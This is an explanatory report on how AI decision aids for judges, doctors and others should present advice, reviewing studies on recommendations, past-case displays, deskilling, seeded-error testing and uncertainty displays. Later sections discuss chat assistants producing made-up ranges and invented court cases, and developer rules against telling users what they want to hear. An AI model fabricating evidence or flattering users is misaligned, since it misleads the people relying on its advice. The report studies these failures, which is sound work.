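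The main argument for this design is that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary explanation does not help, because it gives reasons for the AI's answer and against the others.

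Miller is not satisfied with asking users for a first answer before showing them a recommendation, and describes this approach as Bluster pausing before speaking. Once the recommendation appears, users still get no help with any other option.

Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore, and concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. At one of Miller's talks, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster, but Prudence will probably take more effort to use, and people who prefer it in theory may not do the extra work. The proposal is still developing. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest basing it on formal models of argument, so that several AI systems could debate the options.

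### House prices and incomes

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Their adviser measured the evidence from each feature of a house with a formula:

**weight of evidence = log (how common the feature is when the answer is true ÷ how common it is when the answer is false)**

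If 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace but only 30% of other houses do, the ratio is 2. The weight is the logarithm of that ratio, which is positive, so a fireplace is evidence for a high price. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which is evidence against a high price. The proportions came from past sales, so the display summarised past cases without showing them.

| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for the AI's answer, with the answer hidden | Evidence for and against all three prices |
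|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices made significantly better judgments than either other group and took no longer. Hiding only the answer worked badly because people did not know which price the evidence supported and often ignored it.

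However, the researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which put the recommendation at a disadvantage. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates with an AI that is right 90 times in 100, hiding its answer would lead them to accept about two fewer wrong answers but reject six more right ones per 100 cases. The two effects balance when the AI is right about 76% of the time. People would probably trust a better AI more, so that figure could be different in practice, but the result does not show that hiding a strong adviser's answer improves decisions.

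Evidence also doesn't protect people when it is misleading. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone chose medium. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether any of the displays was better than no AI help.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did include such a group and found no benefit. Its 375 participants in Germany each read 20 facts about four individuals and estimated the chance that each individual earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was right about 75% of the time.

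| Display | Average squared error | Seconds per decision | Facts named when explaining decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 | 3.1 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 | 2.0 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 1.9 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 | 1.6 |

Evidence on request was closest to Miller's proposal and had the worst average accuracy, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With only four judgments from each person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The AI's accuracy was also close to the break-even figure from the house-price trial, so we would expect roughly a small difference from that trial's results.

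Only 63% of the people who could request evidence opened both sides for all four individuals. A newer experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), had more success. About two-thirds of participants opened every available document, perhaps because the documents appeared next to the AI's claim and the explanations referred to them. When people used the evidence, they relied on the AI less and were more confident. But participants chose whether to open the documents, so those who did may already have been more careful.

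Kornowicz's last column bears on whether people can still give reasons. People with any kind of AI help named significantly fewer facts about the individuals than people without it, and those shown evidence named no more than those given a recommendation. This may mean they had thought less about the case. But up to half of them mentioned the AI in their explanations, so they may have described a different part of what they did. A better test would be to ask people to explain a particular decision, then check whether changing one of the facts they named would change their answer.

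### Similar X-rays for each diagnosis

*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial closest to showing a range of precedent. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. After a doctor gave a first diagnosis, the system showed the two most similar past X-rays with that diagnosis and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis, but gave no answer of its own.

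The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The rise was not statistically significant, since a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five even if the past cases had made no difference.

The published rates are also enough to calculate the threshold. The doctors went from finding 130 of the 144 fractures to finding 131, and their false alarms fell from 47 to 42. Sensitivity therefore rose from about 1.75 to 1.89, while the threshold stayed near −0.4. A designer would hope for this result, because the doctors became slightly better at telling X-rays with fractures from those without, and didn't change their standard. But the changes are too small to rule out chance, and no comparison group simply looked at the X-rays again.

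The display also favoured the doctor's first diagnosis, because two of the three past cases always shared it. This may help explain why doctors changed their minds so rarely and why, when their confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. The six trainees rated the similar cases as more useful than the ten specialists did, yet none of the trainees became more accurate, while six of the specialists did. Some past cases were also misleading. For example, the closest matches for one hard-to-see fracture were healthy spines.

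Showing doctors past cases without a recommendation therefore seems to leave their judgment largely intact, but partly because the cases have so little effect. In the sepsis trial by Sivaraman and colleagues, by contrast, seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had seen a single recommended treatment.

### Learning when no answer appears

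None of these trials tested whether people could still decide without help afterwards. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this in three experiments. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition principle, such as avocados being high in fat, came up three times, first in a test without help, then with help, and then in another test without help.

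The table shows how much people improved on their first test, as a fraction of the improvement possible. Someone who went from 60% to 80% would score 0.5, having closed half the gap to 100%. The last column shows how much people learned when they heard only whether their answers were right.

| Help | Improvement with help | Learning afterwards | Learning with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
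| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than no AI. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result. Asking people for a first answer did not help them learn. Gajos and Mamykina suspect that people who saw a recommendation simply accepted or rejected it.

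The explanations were unusually easy to use. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat needs only one more step to choose the meal with avocado. Eleven prison terms don't lead to an answer so directly. People in the house-price trial struggled with evidence when its meaning was unclear. The simulated AI was always right, so we can't tell from the experiments what people would learn from a faulty one. People who enjoy hard thinking learned more from the explanations than people who don't (0.39 compared with 0.26).

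A recommendation may still teach something if its explanation addresses the user's likely mistake. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) studied explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. People did better on their own after these explanations than after ones that covered only the AI's choice, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a method for testing people after AI help ends. For the burglar, the AI might explain why 12 months is more suitable than the 20 the judge had in mind.

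### Skill after the help ends

Help from AI can also leave people worse at working without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic or reading problems. After losing access, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites similar results from several fields after practice with unrestricted AI.

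*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied people solving logic puzzles. Those who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but their later skill depended more on how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked. Weaker solvers may also have asked for more help, so the requests may not have caused all of the difference.

Evidence from professionals is more limited. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations). After clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4%. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the fall is a reason for concern but does not prove that AI caused it. The paper also mentions an experiment that detected no later loss of skill.

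None of these studies compared a range of past cases with a single recommendation. A court could do so by giving some judges the range, others a recommendation and others neither for several months, then asking all of them to sentence new burglaries unaided. It should check whether they still distinguish serious burglaries from minor ones as well as whether their average is sensible, because a judge who had memorised "12 months" would get the average right.

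## Testing whether people notice the adviser's errors

A judge who thinks carefully about a burglary case can still miss a mistake in the advice, because the fact that would reveal it may not be on the screen. A list of past cases can reveal some errors that a single figure would not, as in the earlier example of the misfiled armed robbery. But a list can make other errors harder to spot, because it makes the advice look well supported.

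### Eight kinds of error

| Error | In the burglary case | One figure | Chart of past terms | List of cases with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread facts | The adviser credits a first offender with earlier convictions | Hidden | Hidden | Visible if the listed burglars all have records |
| Wrong comparables | The search returns armed robberies | Hidden | Sometimes visible as a cluster of long terms | Visible |
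| Too few cases | The search finds only three | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Missing cases | The database has no sentences without prison | Hidden | Hidden | Mostly hidden |
| Biased history | Judges have been harsher on one group | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden unless the judge can compare groups |
| Outdated practice | Most terms predate a change in the law | Hidden | Visible only with dates | Visible with dates |
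| Invented cases | A language model makes up two burglaries | Hidden | Hidden | Visible only to someone who looks them up |
| Bad step from cases to recommendation | The median is 12 months but the adviser says 24 | Hidden | Visible if the recommendation is beside the chart | Visible if the recommendation is beside the list |

A judge who sees one figure can notice these errors only if the figure looks odd, which requires a large error and some experience of burglary cases. A list gives the judge more chances to notice them, if the judge reads it. But it does little to reveal bias in past decisions, because every entry can be an accurate record of a biased decision. The adviser's own past advice may have influenced those decisions, as described earlier.

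### An error that a list reveals

Suppose the burglar is 19 and has no previous convictions, but the adviser confuses him with a man of the same name who has three. It searches for burglars with records like the other man's and finds nine, who got between 14 and 36 months. It recommends the median, 24 months.

A judge who sees only that figure may think it harsh but assume the adviser had a reason. A chart of the nine terms would make the error harder to catch, because 24 months falls in the middle. But if the judge saw a list that included the facts of each case, they would read entries such as "two earlier convictions" and "four earlier convictions" and realise that the adviser had compared a first offender with repeat offenders.

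Another, simpler safeguard would be for the top of the screen to show the facts the adviser searched for, such as "burglary, occupied house, three earlier convictions". The judge could then spot the mistake in seconds, whatever the rest of the display looked like.

### An error that a range hides

In a second version, the adviser reads the burglar's facts correctly, but its database came from the prison service and, like the American JSIN averages, leaves out everyone who avoided prison. Of 25 comparable burglars, 14 got probation or unpaid work, and the other 11 got the familiar prison terms of 6 to 36 months.

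Most of these burglars did not go to prison, but the judge sees only an orderly spread of eleven accurate prison terms, with a median of 12 months. The judge would naturally conclude that such burglars always go to prison and that 6 months is lenient.

Showing only "12 months" might do less harm here than showing eleven real cases. A judge who would normally give a young first offender probation may find the figure odd and ask where it came from. If the judge sees the cases too, they may seem to explain the figure, and the judge may not question it. A newly appointed judge who doesn't know the usual sentence could be misled by either display.

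Checking the entries would not reveal what is missing from the database, because the entries are all correct. The adviser has to state what the database leaves out, for example by labelling the median "prison sentences only".

### How to run a seeded-error test

A court or hospital can compare displays by seeding errors, which means putting mistakes into advice on purpose to see whether users catch them. The falsified skin diagnoses and skewed damages awards described earlier were seeded errors, but each trial used only one kind. A broader test could work like this:

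1. Choose closed cases, so that a mistake harms nobody, and have a panel agree on which answers are acceptable.
2. Prepare correct advice for most cases and seed errors in the rest. Draw the errors from several of the eight types, and make each one shift the advice by a similar amount.
3. Assign each participant at random to a display, such as a single figure, a chart, a list, or a figure beside a list. Put the same errors in all of them.
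4. Ask for a decision and a reason. A judge who rejects "24 months" out of general leniency has not caught the error.
5. Count the share of errors that people catch and the share of correct advice that they reject.

Someone should also check that each seeded error is an error. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons behind an AI's insulin doses in ten cases and had experts confirm that none of the shuffled reasons fitted a rare but plausible patient. The researchers did not tell the clinicians that the reasons were faulty.

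The test must count both the errors people catch and the correct advice they reject, because a person who rejects all advice catches every error. Suppose people with one display catch 50% of errors and reject 10% of correct advice, while people with another catch 65% and reject 25%. The earlier sensitivity formula gives 1.28 for the first group and 1.06 for the second. The second group catches more errors because they are more suspicious of all advice, but they are slightly worse at telling good advice from bad.

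The number of judgments needed in each group is roughly:

**judgments per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between p₁ and p₂ (its power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For catch rates of 50% and 65%, the formula gives 167, and a slightly more exact version gives about 170.

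Those judgments must be independent, but several from one person are not, because a careful judge will tend to catch more than one error. If each judge sees five errors and the correlation between one judge's results is 0.2, the test needs 1.8 times as many judgments, which means about 62 judges in each group instead of 34. Comparing displays separately for all eight types of error would take eight times as many judgments, so a small court should concentrate on the errors its own adviser is most likely to make.

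### An explanation that should have exposed the error

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants noticed an AI adviser's errors. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

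The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, and their accuracy on these, 73.0%, served as the baseline. Six cases came with an AI's ratings, and for three of those the researchers used a deliberately biased model. One such model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marked the parts of the X-ray that the AI had relied on.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
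|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmap reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so the heatmap may still have a modest benefit.

The researchers tried to make the error obvious. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a heatmap that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80. In MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jabbour says the team expected clinicians to notice when the AI focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

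To catch the error, a clinician had to understand what a heatmap means, recognise that the marked area was irrelevant, and then distrust the rating. A judge who reads "four earlier convictions" beside a first offender's name has an easier task. But no group in the trial saw past cases, so the trial didn't test whether past cases would have worked better.

Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is unbiased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. When they also saw a heatmap, it was 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

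Written explanations can persuade people without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when participants with no experience of AI disagreed with the AI's suggestion, they switched to it 77% of the time if it was right and 73% of the time if it was wrong.

### When alternatives and sources lend support

A list of possible answers might lead people to doubt the first one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some had no help. The rest saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

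| Display | Accuracy compared with no help | Adopted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong. For the list of five, the figures refer to the top diagnosis. Radiologists who saw alternatives were therefore much more likely to adopt the AI's top diagnosis when it was wrong. In the sepsis trial by Sivaraman and colleagues, a list of options also failed to protect physicians from poor advice.

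However, GPT-4 answered separately for each format and made different mistakes. It got 5 of the 20 cases wrong when it gave a single diagnosis, 7 when it ranked five possible diagnoses and 4 when it reasoned step by step. The wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may simply have been more tempting. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

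Sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer medical questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answers. The AI used Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

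How well the physicians resisted wrong advice depended heavily on whether they thought the passages supported it. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Apparent support also helped physicians who had been wrong. They adopted the AI's correct answer 77% of the time when a passage seemed to support it, and 34% when none did.

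These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad passages at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated them more generously. Still, Chanda and colleagues identify a plausible danger in passages that are about the right disease but don't establish the answer.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from crowdsourced experiments, in which citations made correct claims about data seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. The citations linked each claim to the analysis behind it, which may have been easier to check than a medical textbook. Past burglary cases can expose a bad recommendation if the judge compares their facts with the present case, but they may just make it seem more authoritative if the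 judge notices only that they are all burglaries.

### Showing how unsure the adviser is

An adviser can also show its range of possible values. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate the rents of seven apartments. After making a first estimate, each person saw a model's prediction and could revise. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a curve of possible rents, shaped like a narrow bell, a wide bell, a lopsided hump or two separate peaks.

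With the two-peaked curve, the prediction lay in the gap between the peaks, where the rent was very unlikely to be according to the model, so people should have been wary of it. Yet on average, their final estimates were no further from the prediction when they saw this curve, or any other, than when they saw no curve. A sentencing chart could have the same effect if half the terms clustered around 6 months and half around 24, and the adviser marked the mean of 15 in the gap.

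The evidence is weak, because each group had only about 19 people and the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). McGrath and colleagues also awarded bonuses as if the model's prediction were the true rent, so the experiment measured how much a curve persuades people but gave them no wrong predictions to catch.

Other research is more favourable. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) compared no AI, a prediction alone, and a prediction with a display of its uncertainty, in a first experiment with 445 people. People made better decisions with the uncertainty display, and this held across three experiments. Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, studied how lay people interpret such displays. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, conclude from qualitative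 evidence that uncertainty can prompt people to reason more analytically and use fewer rules of thumb. This takes more time, but it gives a judge a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

Holstein and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI's price range, and could then revise their estimates. People relied less on wider ranges. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that people whose first estimate fell outside the range moved about 87% of the way to its midpoint when it was very narrow, and about 57% when it was very wide. Those whose first estimate fell inside the range moved only about 30% of the way.

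This is sensible if the width is accurate, but some errors make a range too narrow. Leaving probation out of the database, for example, cuts off the whole lower end. People may also treat a range as confirmation if it includes their first estimate, even if the adviser drew the range from the wrong cases.

Holstein and colleagues told half the participants that the uncertainty came from natural variation in house prices, and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. The explanation made no significant difference to how far people followed the advice. A judge ought to care whether a range is wide because judges disagree about sentencing or because the adviser found only four cases, which makes its advice weaker. The display may need to explain what having so few cases means, for instance by telling the judge that the range could change a great deal with a few more.

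The design of an uncertainty display can also help with one error and hurt with another. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies and marked each with either a decimal score or a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the researchers put the correct reply second.

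| Scores of first and second reply | Traffic lights | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In the first email, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the correct reply. In the second, two yellow lights suggested a tie and may have encouraged people to compare the replies, while people who saw scores were shown a clear favourite. Markus and colleagues caution that the emails also differed in difficulty. The groups differed by a similar amount on one email where the AI was right, and the researchers could not explain why.

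People may also misread uncertainty displays. In interviews for *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users struggled to interpret the uncertainty of a forecast even with a note on how to read it. One asked how the uncertainty differed from the forecast. A seeded-error test should therefore include a few questions about what the display means, so researchers can distinguish users who misread it from those who read it correctly but missed the error.

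### Similar cases with the AI's past mistakes

The most promising result for past cases comes from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a small study by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023). The 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions a biography described. Each person judged 16 cases alone and then again with an AI's prediction, thinking aloud.

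Chen and colleagues picked the 16 cases so that the AI was wrong in 6 of them. In half the cases, the AI's prediction came with weights showing how much each feature or word had influenced it. In the other half, it came with the two most similar past cases, and participants saw the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

| | No AI | Feature weights | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on incomes | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
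| Accuracy on professions | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI alone was right in 62.5% of these cases, so people shown similar cases did better than they or the AI did alone. In the published counts, the AI was wrong in 78 decisions with each display. In those decisions, the number of right answers fell from 31 before the advice to 16 after it with feature weights, but only from 38 to 34 with similar cases.

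The AI's visible mistakes seem to have mattered most. When the AI was wrong about the present case, participants reached the right answer in 20 of 23 decisions if it had also been wrong about both similar cases, but in only 9 of 33 if it had been right about both. One earlier mistake was not enough of a warning, as participants were then right in 5 of 22 decisions.

A sentencing adviser could copy this by showing, beside each past burglary, the term it would have recommended and the term the judge imposed. If it would have recommended 20 and 26 months in two cases where judges gave 8 and 10, the present judge would have good reason to doubt its recommendation of 24 months in the current case. The comparison is fair only if the adviser did not learn from those two cases. It also uses the earlier judges' sentences as the standard, so it would not reveal a bias the adviser shares with them.

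The extra caution also made participants slightly less likely to accept correct advice. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they accepted the correction in 26 of 42 decisions with similar cases, compared with 25 of 35 with feature weights. Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory, and the think-aloud method may have made people more careful than usual. A larger trial with judges or doctors should test this finding and include a group that sees the similar cases without the AI's past predictions.

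### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In most of these tests, the AI was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases. A good adviser makes far fewer errors, and people are likely to miss a larger share of them. Research on visual search has found a similar pattern. For example, people searching luggage X-rays miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare.

This is partly because doubts about a reliable adviser are usually wrong. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 recommendations with the same skill each time, and doubts 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones.

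| | Adviser wrong 10% of the time | Adviser wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations that raise doubt | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
| Good recommendations that raise doubt | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of doubts that are justified | 47% | 7% |

With the better adviser, the judge finds that 93% of doubts turn out to be unfounded and may reasonably start to ignore them. The judge would then accept the few real errors too.

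Checking also becomes less rewarding as the adviser improves. If each check takes five minutes, the judge spends about an hour per error caught with the weaker adviser and more than ten hours with the better one. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the ease of deferring to it. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

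A short run of good advice might make people less alert to errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much those suggestions contributed to the readers' errors.

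Rare errors are also hard to study unless researchers plant them. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. At that rate, a test that needs 170 errors per group would require about 7,500 observations per group. The choice of denominator also matters. Pathologists were misled into adopting a wrong prediction in 12 observations, which is 0.2% of the total but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong.

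A more realistic seeded-error test would give each participant 20 recommendations with a single error near the end, keeping the error rate at 5%. Each group would have 170 people, and each person would provide one independent judgment. Few courts have that many judges, so several would have to run the test together.

Planting errors can also help keep people alert in everyday use. Airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans and tell the screener immediately afterwards. A court or hospital could run training sessions on closed cases, planting errors in the adviser's output and revealing them immediately afterwards, so that users find errors often enough for checking to seem worthwhile.

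## How conversational assistants should answer

A court or hospital can build an adviser on its own records. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a language model, which produces text from patterns it learned in training, and often a web search, but they usually have no case database. They can still write a sentence that sounds like a summary of past cases.

Suppose a marketing manager loses her job after eight years at a company with 80 employees. The law where she lives sets no minimum severance pay. The company offers her eight weeks' pay if she agrees not to sue and not to work for a competitor for six months. She asks an assistant how much to request, and it replies, "Managers with your length of service usually get 8 to 16 weeks."

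### Counted and generated ranges

That reply could be a counted range, meaning the assistant searched a collection of severance agreements that the user can open, found 20 like hers and calculated that the middle half ran from 8 to 16 weeks. It could also be a generated range, which is the model's guess at what other people received, made without consulting any records.

A generated range may be accurate. The model's training text probably included many articles about severance, and a common rule of thumb, two weeks' pay for each year of service, would give this manager 16 weeks. But the figures don't come from a particular set of agreements. If she asks how many cases the range covers and the assistant answers "about 20", the model may have generated that number too.

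A counted range can also be wrong, since a web search might mostly find law firms advertising their best settlements. But the user could discover this by opening the pages. If an assistant names a salary survey from memory, the range is still a generated one until someone opens the survey and finds the figures in it.

### Why a generated range adds no evidence

If the assistant first recommends 12 weeks and then says that people usually get 8 to 16, the recommendation looks well supported because it falls in the middle of the range. But the same model produced both, and it would probably have put a range around 12 even if 12 was unreasonable.

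The weight-of-evidence formula described earlier is based on the chance of seeing something if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If the model would write a range around its own recommendation 95% of the time, whether the recommendation is good or bad, that ratio is 1, and the range should not make the manager any more confident in the 12 weeks. Twenty real agreements with a median of 12 weeks should make her more confident, because she would be much less likely to find them if the typical payment were 20 weeks.

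The first answer may still be useful, since the model was trained on real text, but the range doesn't give her a second reason to believe it. It could if the model's ranges reliably widened when its answers were less accurate, but a developer would have to establish that by comparing the ranges with real outcomes. In the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues, people relied more on narrow ranges, so a generated range that is too narrow could be especially persuasive.

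Asking the same question 20 times doesn't solve the problem either, because the spread of the replies reflects how much the model's output varies, not what 20 employees received.

Invented court cases are the best-documented example of generated precedent. In 2023, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because it omits inventions that nobody noticed and filings that contained none.

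Searching real documents reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The tests date from 2024, so current tools may do much better. But some errors involved real cases that did not support the claim, and a user who only checked that the case existed would have missed them. The manager therefore needs to see the number of weeks in each agreement as well as a working link.

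### How closely models match real distributions

Generated ranges would be more useful if language models reliably reproduced the spread of real outcomes. Most tests of this use opinions, because surveys provide a known distribution for comparison. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with those of 60 US demographic groups. The models differed from the groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback gave nearly all the probability to one answer, even when the public was divided.

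How a user asks also matters. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models were better at describing a group's spread of opinions than at reproducing it by simulating the group's members. So a user would probably learn more by asking what share of people hold a view than by asking for an opinion 100 times and counting the replies.

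Newer models may well match surveys better than these did, but severance pay is a harder test. Polling organisations publish their results, whereas severance agreements are often confidential, and the ones people discuss online may be unusual. A model could therefore match opinion polls closely and still estimate poorly what managers receive when they leave small companies.

### Showing all the reasonable answers

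*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models should represent the variety of human views and describes three ways to do it. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the full range of reasonable answers in one reply. A "steerable" model answers from whichever perspective the user chooses. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as people in a particular population would.

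The distributional version is useful for simulating a survey but could mislead someone who wants advice. Suppose 70% of employment lawyers would tell the manager to negotiate and 30% would tell her to sign. If 100 people in her position consulted the model, about 70 would read "negotiate" and about 30 "sign", and none would learn that lawyers disagree. The Overton version makes more sense for an adviser because each user sees both answers and the reasons for them.

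To show a range of answers, someone has to decide which ones are reasonable, and a developer that leaves out an unpopular view may be leaving out the correct one. Including every view also causes problems, especially on questions of fact, where a long list can make a settled matter look open. A list also may not improve decisions. In the sepsis trial by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw several options did no better than those who saw a single recommendation.

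An assistant could reduce these problems by showing a range only on questions of value or preference, and by saying how common each answer is. But it would also need a source for those frequencies. Without a survey, "most employment lawyers would negotiate" is as much a guess as a generated range.

### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values, including honesty and human agency. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

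According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. To follow the honesty rule, an assistant would have to label any range it generates as its own estimate. The model should also approach questions objectively by default. It can take a side when asked, but it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

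*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about users who might change their minds if they thought for longer. Under this passage, the model may point out, for instance, that someone could regret sending an angry email. But it should not act on its own forecast of what the user would choose after more thought, because that choice belongs to the user. The assistant could therefore remind the manager that signing means giving up her right to sue, but should not assume that she really wants a fight. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

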